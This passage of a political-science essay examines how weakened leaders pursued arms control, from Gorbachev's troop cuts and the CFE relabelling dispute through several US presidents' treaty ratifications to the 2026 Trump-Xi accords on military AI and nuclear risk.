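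The army carried out the withdrawals. In October 1989, roughly halfway through the period Gorbachev had set, the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawal* estimated that about half the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe. Progress elsewhere was much slower. The Council, which coordinates American intelligence assessments, judged the withdrawals consistent with Gorbachev's commitment.

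The announcement astonished American analysts. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that if his office had predicted it a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". His analysts had struggled to get others to consider a cut of even 50,000 or 60,000 troops.

### Whether a leader's risk makes a promise believable

Bowen uses the speech to argue that weakness can make a leader more persuasive abroad if the leader has accepted it deliberately. Governments often try to reassure rivals with gestures that require sacrifice, but a rival may still suspect a trick because an autocrat can make the population bear the burden. Bowen says officials in the other country look at who would suffer if the gesture failed. They believe it is sincere if the leader has angered generals or party colleagues who could remove him.

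In 1956 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, doubted that the Soviet military would accept a cut of a million men. Khrushchev answered that "the Soviet government would handle its generals". Bowen treats such friction between leaders and their militaries as the evidence that foreign officials look for.

He tests the argument on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States, and finds that Washington believed five.

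| Year | Soviet signal | Did Washington believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Disarmament proposals of 10 May | No |
| 1955 | Treaty ending the occupation of Austria | No |
| 1956 | Troop cut | No |
| 1960 | Troop cut | Yes |
| 1972 | SALT I | Yes |
| 1972 | Basic Principles Agreement, a code of conduct | No |
| 1975 | Helsinki Accords on European security | Yes |
| 1979 | SALT II | Yes |
| 1988 | Troop cut | Yes |

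Bowen adds that officials discount gestures that weakness has forced on a leader, as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did with Soviet offers in the 1950s. They also discount promises from a leader who has taken so much risk that he may soon fall. A leader is therefore most credible when he could have avoided the risk and will probably survive it.

The evidence for this is suggestive. Bowen himself treats the Basic Principles Agreement as a counterexample, because the Nixon administration dismissed it even though Soviet leaders had tried to show that they were taking a political risk. Timing could also explain the results, since three of the four signals that Washington disbelieved came while Dulles was secretary of state, and all five that it believed came after he had left. Bowen considers whether officials' fixed views of the Soviet Union explain the results and concedes that these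 views sometimes led them to dismiss a signal. The theory would also be hard to refute unless a researcher measured the risk before knowing how Washington reacted, because too little risk, too much risk and forced risk can all explain disbelief.

Goldfien and Bowen also read Gorbachev differently, but they disagree less than it seems, because Goldfien writes mostly about Soviet public opinion and Bowen about the army and party. If an autocratic dove is as free to make concessions as Goldfien suggests, he risks little by making them, so by Bowen's reasoning Washington had little reason to believe Gorbachev.

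The new Bush administration believed that Gorbachev meant what he said, but that did not persuade it to act. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, thought that hardliners might overthrow Gorbachev and reverse his policies. In September 1989 a presidential directive called for changes in the Soviet military that Moscow could undo only "at great cost". This is the lock-in argument from the partner's side, since the partner wants cuts that the leader's successor would struggle to reverse. The National Security Archive argues that Bush's pause lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. If so, doubts about how long Gorbachev would last delayed agreements while he could still deliver them.

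### Tanks beyond the Urals

By late 1990 the doubts had become more reasonable. Lithuania had declared independence in March, and Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's main rival, had become head of the Russian republic's parliament in May. With the economy failing, Gorbachev turned to hardliners in the party, army and KGB for support. Shevardnadze resigned in December, warning of dictatorship, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed civilians in Vilnius.

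In the middle of this, on 19 November 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces each between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and also limited aircraft and helicopters, according to the encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. Countries had to get rid of equipment above their limits within 40 months and open their bases to inspectors.

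The day before the signing, officials in Vienna laid out books listing each country's forces. Soviet holdings west of the Urals had fallen by more than half since 1988, according to figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!*, part of a history of the treaty's inspections.

| Soviet equipment west of the Urals | July 1988 | November 1990 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 50% |
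| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 67% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 49% |

Much of this equipment still existed. Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks, and had sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. The treaty did not apply there, so the army would not have to destroy any tank it moved across the mountains before the signing. The transfers went against the purpose of the treaty but broke none of its rules. General Mikhail Moiseyev, Akhromeyev's successor as chief of the General Staff, had disclosed them at a Pentagon press conference in October, and Shevardnadze had sent figures to Secretary of State James Baker.

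American officials at first thought that 20,000 to 40,000 items were missing from the Soviet data. By January 1991 they had reduced the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000, so the suspicion of vast concealment was wrong.

The army's relabelling of its units was harder to excuse. Because the treaty did not cover naval forces, the High Command had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the navy, partly by creating a new branch called coastal defence, and said their weapons no longer counted. The Federation of American Scientists lists 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns in these naval units. The total of 3,738 equals about 6% of the tanks, guns and armoured vehicles Moscow had declared. The army also left out about 1,800 armoured vehicles it had assigned to the rocket forces.

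Soviet diplomats may not have known what the army was doing. In early October their chief CFE negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, told colleagues that inspectors would have about 1,600 Soviet sites to visit. The books presented in November listed fewer than 1,000. It seems likelier that the General Staff hadn't told him than that he was misleading his colleagues, since he would have known that the data exchange would expose him within weeks.

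In December the American negotiator, James Woolsey, went to Moscow to settle the matter. Yazov, whom Gorbachev had appointed for his loyalty, refused to consider any change, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body!" The army repeated its figures in February 1991, and Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. In March Baker told the new Soviet foreign minister that twenty-two countries had signed the treaty and only one had changed the rules.

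Letters from Bush and visits from Baker had achieved nothing by late May, when Gorbachev sent Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Gorbachev ordered him "not to come home without this problem being resolved". Gorbachev had settled the Oka question in 1987 by excluding the chief of the General Staff, but four years later he needed Moiseyev to make the deal, presumably because the army might not have accepted it from anyone else.

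The army could still extract substantial concessions. The naval units kept their weapons, though the Soviet Union agreed to count them and make equal reductions elsewhere. It could make half of the offsetting tank and gun reductions east of the Urals, outside the treaty area, and meet part of the armoured vehicle quota by converting 753 vehicles to a type the treaty didn't limit. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (14 June 1991) made the naval ceilings binding. It also allowed the rocket forces 1,701 armoured vehicles. The Americans accepted that exception partly because they worried about the security of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became unstable. Moscow separately pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 tanks, guns and vehicles beyond the Urals by the end of 1995.

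In Putnam's terms, this came close to involuntary defection. But Gorbachev may have known about the relabelling and tolerated it to keep the army's support while he relied on it against the republics. The available evidence doesn't show whether he was unaware or unwilling to intervene. Either way, he depended on the officers whose compliance the treaty required.

### The delay over START

Soviet politics was only one cause of the long wait for START. Gorbachev had wanted the treaty in 1988, and Bush's review held up the talks in early 1989. In September 1989 Shevardnadze removed the largest obstacle by dropping the demand that the United States promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. Disputes remained over mobile missiles, how to count weapons and how to check the count. The State Department's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990*, a list of diplomatic documents, shows that negotiators were still working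 on the treaty when Baker and Shevardnadze met in Houston in December 1990.

Bush also faced pressure from Congress, which expected savings as the Cold War ended. In February 1990 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner warned him that Congress would not fund the rest of the American nuclear modernisation programme, including new land-based missiles and large numbers of B-2 bombers, without a major arms control breakthrough. The State Department's *Preface* to its START documents says that this warning led Bush to propose limits in March on mobile missiles with multiple warheads. Like Nixon with Safeguard, Bush had more reason to bargain away weapons that Congress might not fund.

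Soviet decline also affected the Americans' timetable. After the Gulf War ended in early 1991, with the Soviet economy shrinking fast, Bush told his advisers to push for an agreement before a summer summit in Moscow. Negotiators finished on 29 July, less than seven weeks after the CFE dispute ended, and the two presidents signed two days later. During the same visit Bush met Yeltsin, by then the elected president of Russia.

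American doubts about Gorbachev's survival were a reason to wait in 1989 but a reason to hurry in 1991, probably because the negotiations were further along. In 1989 Washington could put off difficult decisions without losing anything it already had. By 1991 it had a nearly complete treaty that would cut Soviet long-range weapons, and there might soon have been nobody on the Soviet side to sign it.

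### After the coup

Yazov and other senior officials, including the head of the KGB, tried to seize power on 19 August 1991, while Gorbachev was on holiday in Crimea. The coup collapsed within three days. Police arrested its leaders, and Akhromeyev, who had supported them, killed himself. Gorbachev returned to Moscow weaker than he had been in the spring, having lost much of his remaining authority to Yeltsin, but the men who had done most to obstruct arms control were gone.

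On 27 September Bush telephoned Gorbachev and told him that the United States was about to withdraw a large part of its short-range nuclear arsenal without waiting for a treaty. The cuts included all land-based nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and the tactical nuclear weapons carried on ships. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with matching Soviet measures, according to documents described in *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (History News Network, 2016). The Soviet government had taken seven months to resolve the dispute over a few thousand items of naval equipment, but it answered Bush's much larger proposal in eight days.

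In an account quoted on the blog ohomen171 (2016), Grachev described how the government prepared its answer. The foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the KGB all took part, but Gorbachev added Yakovlev and Yuri Ryzhov, another reformer, as "democratic counterweights" to the military-industrial complex. In 1987 he had kept the generals away from a decision, but this time he let them take part and made sure they had opponents.

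These cuts help separate the effect of a weak state from that of a weak leader. The country's poverty gave Gorbachev a reason to reduce his forces in every period, although Bowen notes the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's view that economic pressure was not enough on its own to force the cuts of 1988. In February 1988 Gorbachev told the Politburo that better relations with Washington were an opportunity to spend less on the military, and Kataev, the arms-industry official, later estimated the savings from the reductions. The army's ability to resist, by contrast, varied, and its resistance was greatest in 1990 and early 1991, when Gorbachev most needed its support.

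Lisa Baglione's *To Agree or Not to Agree* (1999), an earlier book with the same title as Goldfien's article, likewise explains superpower arms control by leaders' goals and their ability to impose those goals on their own governments. The events of autumn 1991 suggest that this ability depends on whose consent a leader needs. Gorbachev had lost almost all his general authority, but he needed only the consent of a defeated military, not that of a legislature.

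The arrangement was also easier for both presidents than a treaty because it included no inspections and no legal obligation to complete the withdrawals. Both had an unusually strong reason to act quickly, since thousands of small nuclear weapons were scattered across a country that was breaking up. A leader in Gorbachev's position might not have been able to deliver the same cuts if the other side had insisted on verification.

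The Soviet collapse disrupted START more. The Senate had not yet approved the treaty when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 the four countries and the United States signed a protocol in Lisbon that made all of them parties to the treaty. The Senate approved it that October, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, almost three years after Gorbachev had left office.

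## What happened when other weakened presidents sought agreements

Nixon, Reagan and Gorbachev all signed arms control agreements while in trouble at home, and historians know their negotiations well partly because they ended in agreements. A fairer test should also include presidents whose agreements stalled or never got started. Between 1968 and 2010, six other presidents pursued an agreement with Moscow, or a worldwide ban on nuclear tests, while politically weak, though this list still omits any president who felt too weak to try.

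### Six more presidents

Lyndon Johnson became a lame duck on 31 March 1968, when he announced that he would not run again. He wanted to open talks with Moscow on long-range missiles, and the two governments were about to announce a date when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August. Johnson called the talks off. He hoped to revive them after the November election, but Nixon, the winner, did not support the idea. Nixon's administration then slowed the process to review it (Miller 1984, *Politics over Promise*). Johnson did sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, in July 1968. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 15 after he left office.

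When Reagan challenged Gerald Ford for the 1976 Republican nomination, Ford dropped the word "détente" from his speeches and put the nearly complete SALT II on hold. He later regretted it. Miller, a security scholar then at Harvard, thinks the decision helped delay the treaty by several years. Ford still signed a less prominent treaty in May 1976, which limited nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The Senate approved it in 1990, by 98 to 0.

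Jimmy Carter inherited the SALT II text and set it aside in March 1977 to propose much deeper cuts. The Soviets rejected them, complaining privately that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the terms he had agreed with Ford. By the time Carter signed a treaty in June 1979, he was unpopular and faced an election the next year. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty by 9 to 6 in November, but the full Senate never voted on it.

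George H. W. Bush had lost the 1992 election when he and Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, 17 days before Bill Clinton took over. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carried more than one. The Senate approved it by 87 to 4 in 1996, so Bush's defeat does not appear to have hurt its chances there. The obstacle was the Russian parliament, where many members thought the terms favoured the United States. It did not approve the treaty until 2000, and it attached conditions. START II never entered into force.

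Clinton was on course for re-election when he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999, eight months after acquitting him in his impeachment trial. Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, doubts the timing was a coincidence and thinks many conservatives used the treaty to punish a president they had failed to remove. But the White House also ran a poor campaign, and Clinton never put a senior official in charge of it. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona had been quietly gathering votes against the treaty since the spring. When the Republican leader suddenly offered a vote with only ten hours of debate, Democrats who had been demanding one felt unable to refuse.

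Clinton's record with another treaty suggests that the White House's campaign for ratification mattered at least as much as the scandal. In September 1996, well before the scandal broke, he had to withdraw the Chemical Weapons Convention from the Senate after his election opponent, Bob Dole, opposed it. The next April, after a serious White House effort, the Senate, still under Republican control, approved it by 74 to 26.

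Barack Obama signed New START in April 2010, seven months before the Democrats lost the House. They kept the Senate, but he still needed at least nine Republican votes to reach the two-thirds majority for approval. The treaty passed by 71 to 26 on 22 December, before the newly elected senators took their seats. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that it would most likely have failed in the new Senate. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank critical of arms control, but the vote count supports her argument. In January, Republican newcomers replaced eight of the 71 senators who had voted yes. If all eight had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the treaty would have had 63 votes, four short of two-thirds of a full Senate.

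| Leader | Kind of weakness | What the leader sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, 1968 | Lame duck | Talks on long-range missiles | Talks did not start until his successor's first year |
| Nixon, 1969–72 | Too few votes in Congress for missile defence | SALT I | Signed and approved, once he was popular |
| Nixon, 1974 | Threat of impeachment | Limits on multiple warheads | No agreement, but he signed two lesser treaties |
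| Ford, 1976 | Challenge from within his party | SALT II | Put on hold |
| Carter, 1979–80 | Low approval, approaching election | SALT II | Signed, never put to a vote, largely observed until 1986 |
| Reagan, 1987–88 | Scandal, loss of the Senate, lame duck | INF Treaty | Signed, approved and carried out |
| Gorbachev, 1990–91 | Opposition in the army and party | CFE and START | Signed, but the army evaded parts of CFE, and START entered into force after he fell |
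| Bush, 1993 | Defeated, 17 days left | START II | Signed, approved by the Senate, never in force |
| Clinton, 1999 | Scandal, opposition Senate | Approval of the test-ban treaty | Rejected |
| Obama, 2010 | Loss of the House | Approval of New START | Approved, in force from 2011 to 2026 |

Seven of these leaders tried to reach an agreement while they were weak, and four of them signed the one they most wanted. Four presidents needed the Senate's approval while weak, and two of them, Reagan and Obama, got it. With so few cases, these rates could easily be due to luck, and luck clearly played a part. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan six months after Carter signed his treaty, before the Senate had voted on it. The Senate voted on Reagan's treaty almost six months after he signed it, two weeks after the same troops had begun to leave.

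### Why doves pay more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* that a dovish president can get a treaty approved but has to concede more than a hawk would, usually by agreeing to extra military spending. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium.

Their model starts from what each person wants. Let *m* be the share of its resources that a country spends on its military, *f* the share that the adversary spends, and *g* how much a person values influence abroad compared with consumption at home. That person's satisfaction is

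(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*).

The first part falls as the country spends more on its forces, and the second part rises as its spending grows relative to the adversary's. Hawks have a high *g*. If the adversary spends 4% of its resources, someone with a *g* of 0.36 wants to spend 8%, someone with 0.25 wants 6%, and someone with 0.20 wants about 5%. If the country currently spends 6%, the person with a *g* of 0.20 would like to cut spending even if the adversary cuts nothing. So when a dovish president proposes a treaty, senators can't tell whether he trusts the adversary or just wants smaller forces.

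The president and an expert senator, such as a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, know whether the adversary will keep its word. The pivotal senator, whose vote decides the matter, does not. The president proposes a treaty, the expert endorses it or declines to, and then the pivotal senator votes.

Suppose Moscow promises to scrap 300 missiles. The pivotal senator would scrap up to 120 American missiles if Moscow will comply, and none if it will cheat. The expert is more hawkish and would scrap at most 60, on the same condition. The president is a dove who would scrap 150 in either case. If he proposes 60, the expert endorses the treaty and it passes. If he proposes 120, the expert refuses to endorse it, and the pivotal senator can't tell whether Moscow will comply, because this president would propose the same treaty even if Moscow were going to cheat. The senator must reject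 such treaties at least some of the time, or the president would have no reason to hold back a bad one. A more hawkish president avoids this problem because his signature is evidence that the treaty is safe.

The dovish president can get his 120 by paying the expert. Suppose the expert would endorse the treaty in return for $20 billion of other weapons if Moscow will comply, but would want $50 billion if it will cheat. Other senators can see the payment, so if the expert accepts $20 billion, they can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president bought the endorsement.

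To test the argument, the three political scientists compare two pairs of similar treaties. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democrat signed the other. Nixon and Carter signed the first pair, and George W. Bush and Obama signed the second.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | What the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | 88–2 | New submarines and bombers that he already wanted |
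| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | None | Growth in defence spending of about 4% a year instead of 3% |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | 95–0 | Little beyond assurances |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads and had no inspection system of its own. New START set a limit of 1,550 but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried, so by some counts it required smaller cuts. The treaties were similar enough that Obama's officials expected an easy vote. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in the White House, later said that Bush could have asked senators to trust him, but that they did not trust Obama to have negotiated the best deal.

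Carter needed an expert's help more urgently to get SALT II through the Senate. Two days after the 1978 midterms Madeleine Albright, then a White House aide, calculated that he had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. By that count about 47 supported the treaty and 29 opposed it, so its opponents needed only five more votes to block it. Senator Henry Jackson compared SALT II to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, came out against it in June 1979. That left Carter seeking the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose judgment on defence other senators respected. Nunn asked for defence spending to grow by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter resisted in July, gave some ground in October and announced about 4% on 12 December. Each extra percentage point of annual growth would make the budget about 5% larger after five years.

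Nunn was still not satisfied, and five days later he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about American military decline. The invasion of Afghanistan then made his position irrelevant. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whose history of the debate is a source for *The Ratification Premium*, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August. Carter may therefore have lost the treaty because he spent time bargaining with Nunn.

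Some details fit the model poorly. The Senate scores used to rank politicians from dove to hawk put Nunn slightly on the dovish side of the pivotal senator. In the model, an expert in that position endorses a safe treaty without any payment. Either the scores misrepresent his views on defence, which is quite possible, or he used the opportunity to get money for the armed forces. Obama's main target was Kyl, who talked with the administration at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Kyl won the promise of money for nuclear weapons but still opposed the treaty. Obama did not withdraw the promise, and he won over another Republican expert, Bob Corker of Tennessee.

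### Whether a weaker president pays more

In the mathematical supplement to *The Ratification Premium*, the smallest payment that will win over the expert makes up for both the cuts that go deeper than the expert wanted and whatever the expert's party would have gained from the president's defeat. The president's popularity does not directly affect either amount. A more dovish president offers a larger payment because he chooses deeper cuts.

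A president's weakness could still lead the opposition party to demand more for its support, because a party that expects to win the next election gains more by denying the president a success. In May 1979 Carter's staff predicted that Baker, who wanted to be president himself, would look for a way to support SALT II while making Carter pay a "huge and well-publicized price".

The model also includes the damage a president suffers when the Senate rejects his treaty, and this can help a weak president. When a dove submits a treaty that no expert has endorsed, the pivotal senator needs to reject such treaties just often enough to discourage presidents from submitting bad ones. Suppose a president who knows that the adversary will cheat would gain 2 points if the treaty passed. If he would lose 1 point from a defeat, the senator can approve a third of these treaties. If he would lose 4 points,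 the senator can approve two thirds, because fewer presidents would risk submitting a bad treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz don't discuss this, but it follows from their formula that a president whom a defeat would ruin is more believable than one with nothing left to lose. An unpopular president who will soon face the voters therefore has an advantage over a lame duck.

Obama's case comes closest to a direct measurement of the effect of political weakness, because he was as much of a dove after the 2010 midterms as before them. He had offered $80 billion for nuclear modernization in May, and he added $4.1 billion, about 5%, after his party lost the House. Most of the money he offered was therefore due to his being a dove rather than to the election loss. The midterms may have mattered more by making Senator Kyl unwilling to support New START whatever Obama offered.

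Clinton's case supports the same conclusion. In 1997 he had just won re-election, yet Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not release the chemical weapons treaty without concessions on other matters, including a reorganisation of the State Department. *The Ratification Premium* suggests that concessions unrelated to defence would look improper, but Helms sought his by blocking a vote rather than by offering an endorsement, and he voted against the treaty in the end.

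Reagan was weaker in 1988 than Clinton was in 1997 but made no comparable concessions to get the INF Treaty ratified, though he did have to accept a condition on how later presidents could interpret it. The concessions demanded of Carter for SALT II seem to have depended more on fear of the Soviet Union than on his popularity. His approval rose sharply in November 1979, after Iranian militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran, but support for the treaty did not.

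### Too little arms control, or too much

Miller wrote after a decade in which the United States had ratified no major arms control treaty. He blamed American politics as much as the Soviet Union or the technical difficulty of checking Soviet compliance. He argued that before a treaty reaches the Senate, a president must win over his own officials, above all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because senators look to them for guidance. John F. Kennedy wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests but settled in 1963 for one that allowed underground tests, because he could not persuade the chiefs to support more. Elections add to the difficulty, because presidents under attack back away from arms control and new presidents take about a year to review their predecessors' policies. Miller estimated that as many as two years in every four could be bad for arms control.

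The record supports his claim about new presidents more than his claim about election years. *The Ratification Premium* lists 15 agreements, from the 1963 test ban to New START. Presidents signed nine in the second or third year of a term and five in election years, including SALT I and the comprehensive test ban. Only START II dates from the year after an election, and the outgoing president signed it. If timing didn't matter, we would expect three or four in each year of the cycle.

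Presidents usually start out popular and lose support later. Because treaties take time to negotiate, presidents tend to sign them after their popularity has started to fall, even if the fall has no effect on their willingness to sign. Comparisons of approval ratings with signatures need to account for this.

Miller also concluded that any agreement that survived so many obstacles would have to be modest. The INF Treaty proved him wrong within four years. He had allowed that a determined president could override many of the obstacles, and Reagan was determined, but Miller's argument gives no reason to expect this of a president in the middle of a scandal. His list of obstacles is also so long that almost any failure would fit it. He even counts the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, on the grounds that they affected arms control by changing American opinion.

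Dodge, by contrast, complains that American leaders want agreements too much. Keith Payne, who wrote the foreword to her study, says that every administration hopes to bring home "a shiny arms control trophy". Dodge argues that judging success by a signature ignores the terms and whether the other side complies. She attributes the approval of New START partly to "political expediency".

If she is right, the weakest presidents should accept the worst terms, because they need a success most. These cases mostly don't fit that prediction. Ford gave up a deal that was almost complete. Nixon took a demanding proposal to Moscow weeks before he resigned, and Reagan refused to trade away missile defence for a summit date. Bush had lost re-election and was about to leave office when he signed START II in January 1993, yet the Russians were the ones who thought the treaty was unfair. Obama had agreed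 the terms of New START before the midterms, so his party's losses could affect only the timing of the vote.

The best evidence for her view comes from the test-ban treaty. According to Bower, American negotiators dropped several terms that moderate Republicans would have liked, including a right to leave after ten years and permission for very small tests. But Clinton was recovering politically at the time, and Bower attributes the concessions to pressure from other countries.

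Miller and Dodge both point out that nuclear arsenals grew quickly during the SALT years. Miller reports that deployed American warheads doubled and Soviet warheads tripled between 1971 and 1980. Dodge blames American restraint, which she thinks Moscow exploited, but the doubling of American warheads does not suggest much restraint. She also claims that New START held back American forces, but neglects what Obama had to promise to get it approved. Such promises, known as the ratification premium, can be so large that a very dovish president ends up spending more on the military overall than a moderate one would, even though his treaty makes deeper cuts.

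Dodge is more persuasive about what happens after ratification. She argues that governments that have staked their reputation on a treaty are slow to admit that the other side is cheating. Her example is Britain's 1930s naval agreement with Germany. When people questioned the size of the new battleship *Bismarck*, Thomas Phillips, a senior naval planner who had helped negotiate the agreement, replied that the main safeguard was the good faith of those who had signed it. The ship displaced 41,700 tons, 19% more than Germany had announced.

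A weak leader with few other achievements would presumably find such an admission even harder. In 1991, by contrast, Bush refused to send the CFE Treaty to the Senate until Moscow dealt with the units its army had relabelled. He had signed that treaty himself, but he had just won the Gulf War and was extremely popular, so he could wait without much political risk.

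## The 2026 AI talks and the conditions that would favour an agreement

Like some earlier presidents, Donald Trump has sought agreements with an adversary while in trouble at home. He can't run for another term, and on 3 November 2026 voters gave the Democrats control of the Senate. PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates* (2026) reports that voters rejected candidates he had picked and complained about high costs after his war against Iran and his tariffs. That autumn he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached several accords on artificial intelligence (AI), and on 19 November they and Vladimir Putin promised talks on nuclear risks. So far, none of these accords restricts what any of the three countries may build.

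### From Beijing to Shenzhen

AI was a minor subject when Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned competition over technology. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counts few major new deals and expects later meetings to manage tensions rather than settle the main conflicts.

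Asked on 24 July about reports that Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on the subject, according to Yicai's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). In September officials held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline.

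They announced these in separate statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement put the next round of talks "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026". The White House called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, and said the Chinese had agreed to use it. The Chinese statement still called the technology AI, and the foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). If the two governments could not agree on a name for the technology, they will probably find it hard to define which systems an agreement covers.

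Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two leaders also met Putin for 80 minutes, and the three issued a declaration. On 5 December RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. That would be their fourth meeting of the year.

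| Subject | Announced | Form | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | September | Separate statements by each government | What the talks should produce |
| Channel for AI incidents | September | Separate statements by each government | Which incidents count, and what each side would report |
| Military crisis communication | September | Promise to sign a memorandum | The terms |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | November | The leaders' agreement, as Bessent described it | Which decisions, and how much involvement |
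| Nuclear risks | November | Joint declaration with Russia | Dates, agenda and any limits |

### What the accords require

The accord on military AI is potentially the most important, but its content is unclear. Bessent described it in three ways in a television interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement.

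These would have different effects. The first would rule out a drone that chooses its own target after losing contact with its operator. The second might allow that drone, because one strike may not count as a major action. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and leave every later decision to machines. Even the strictest version depends on what "involved" means. If an AI system proposes 600 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, a human has been involved in every decision but has had an average of six seconds for each. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the accord would work.

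In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi set a close precedent by agreeing that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's party had just lost the presidential election and he had two months left in office. He could make the pledge because it took no weapon away from the US armed forces and needed no Senate vote. Trump's accord also meets both conditions, so a president's weakness is no great obstacle to accords of this kind.

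The nuclear declaration is a little more definite, because its text has been published. Only the last of the four points printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) concerns nuclear weapons. That point repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and says the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration does not mention AI and, unlike a normal treaty, has no provisions on when it takes effect, how long it lasts or how a country may leave it. The White House published it as a statement, *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

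By some measures the declaration promises less than the same governments promised before. Daryl Kimball notes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that in 2022 the three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war and also expressed a desire to make progress on disarmament. The five have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has produced no tangible results on arms control. Kimball campaigns for disarmament and judges the summit by a demanding standard, but his comparison of the texts is fair.

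The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). But he said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer.

China's position may have moved slightly. It has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). However, Trump told Fox News the same morning that when the Chinese are asked to stop their build-up, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. That is more than half of the US stockpile, so if Trump described the conversation accurately, China still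 holds to that condition in practice.

### What the timing shows

The Republicans' defeat in November can't explain the AI dialogue and the incident channel, because the two governments announced them 39 days before the vote. But a president who expects a defeat may want a success before an election as much as after one. The war with Iran was already under way when Trump went to Beijing in May, so he had much of the same trouble at home, yet AI hardly featured in the meeting. His political position alone therefore doesn't explain why AI became important by September.

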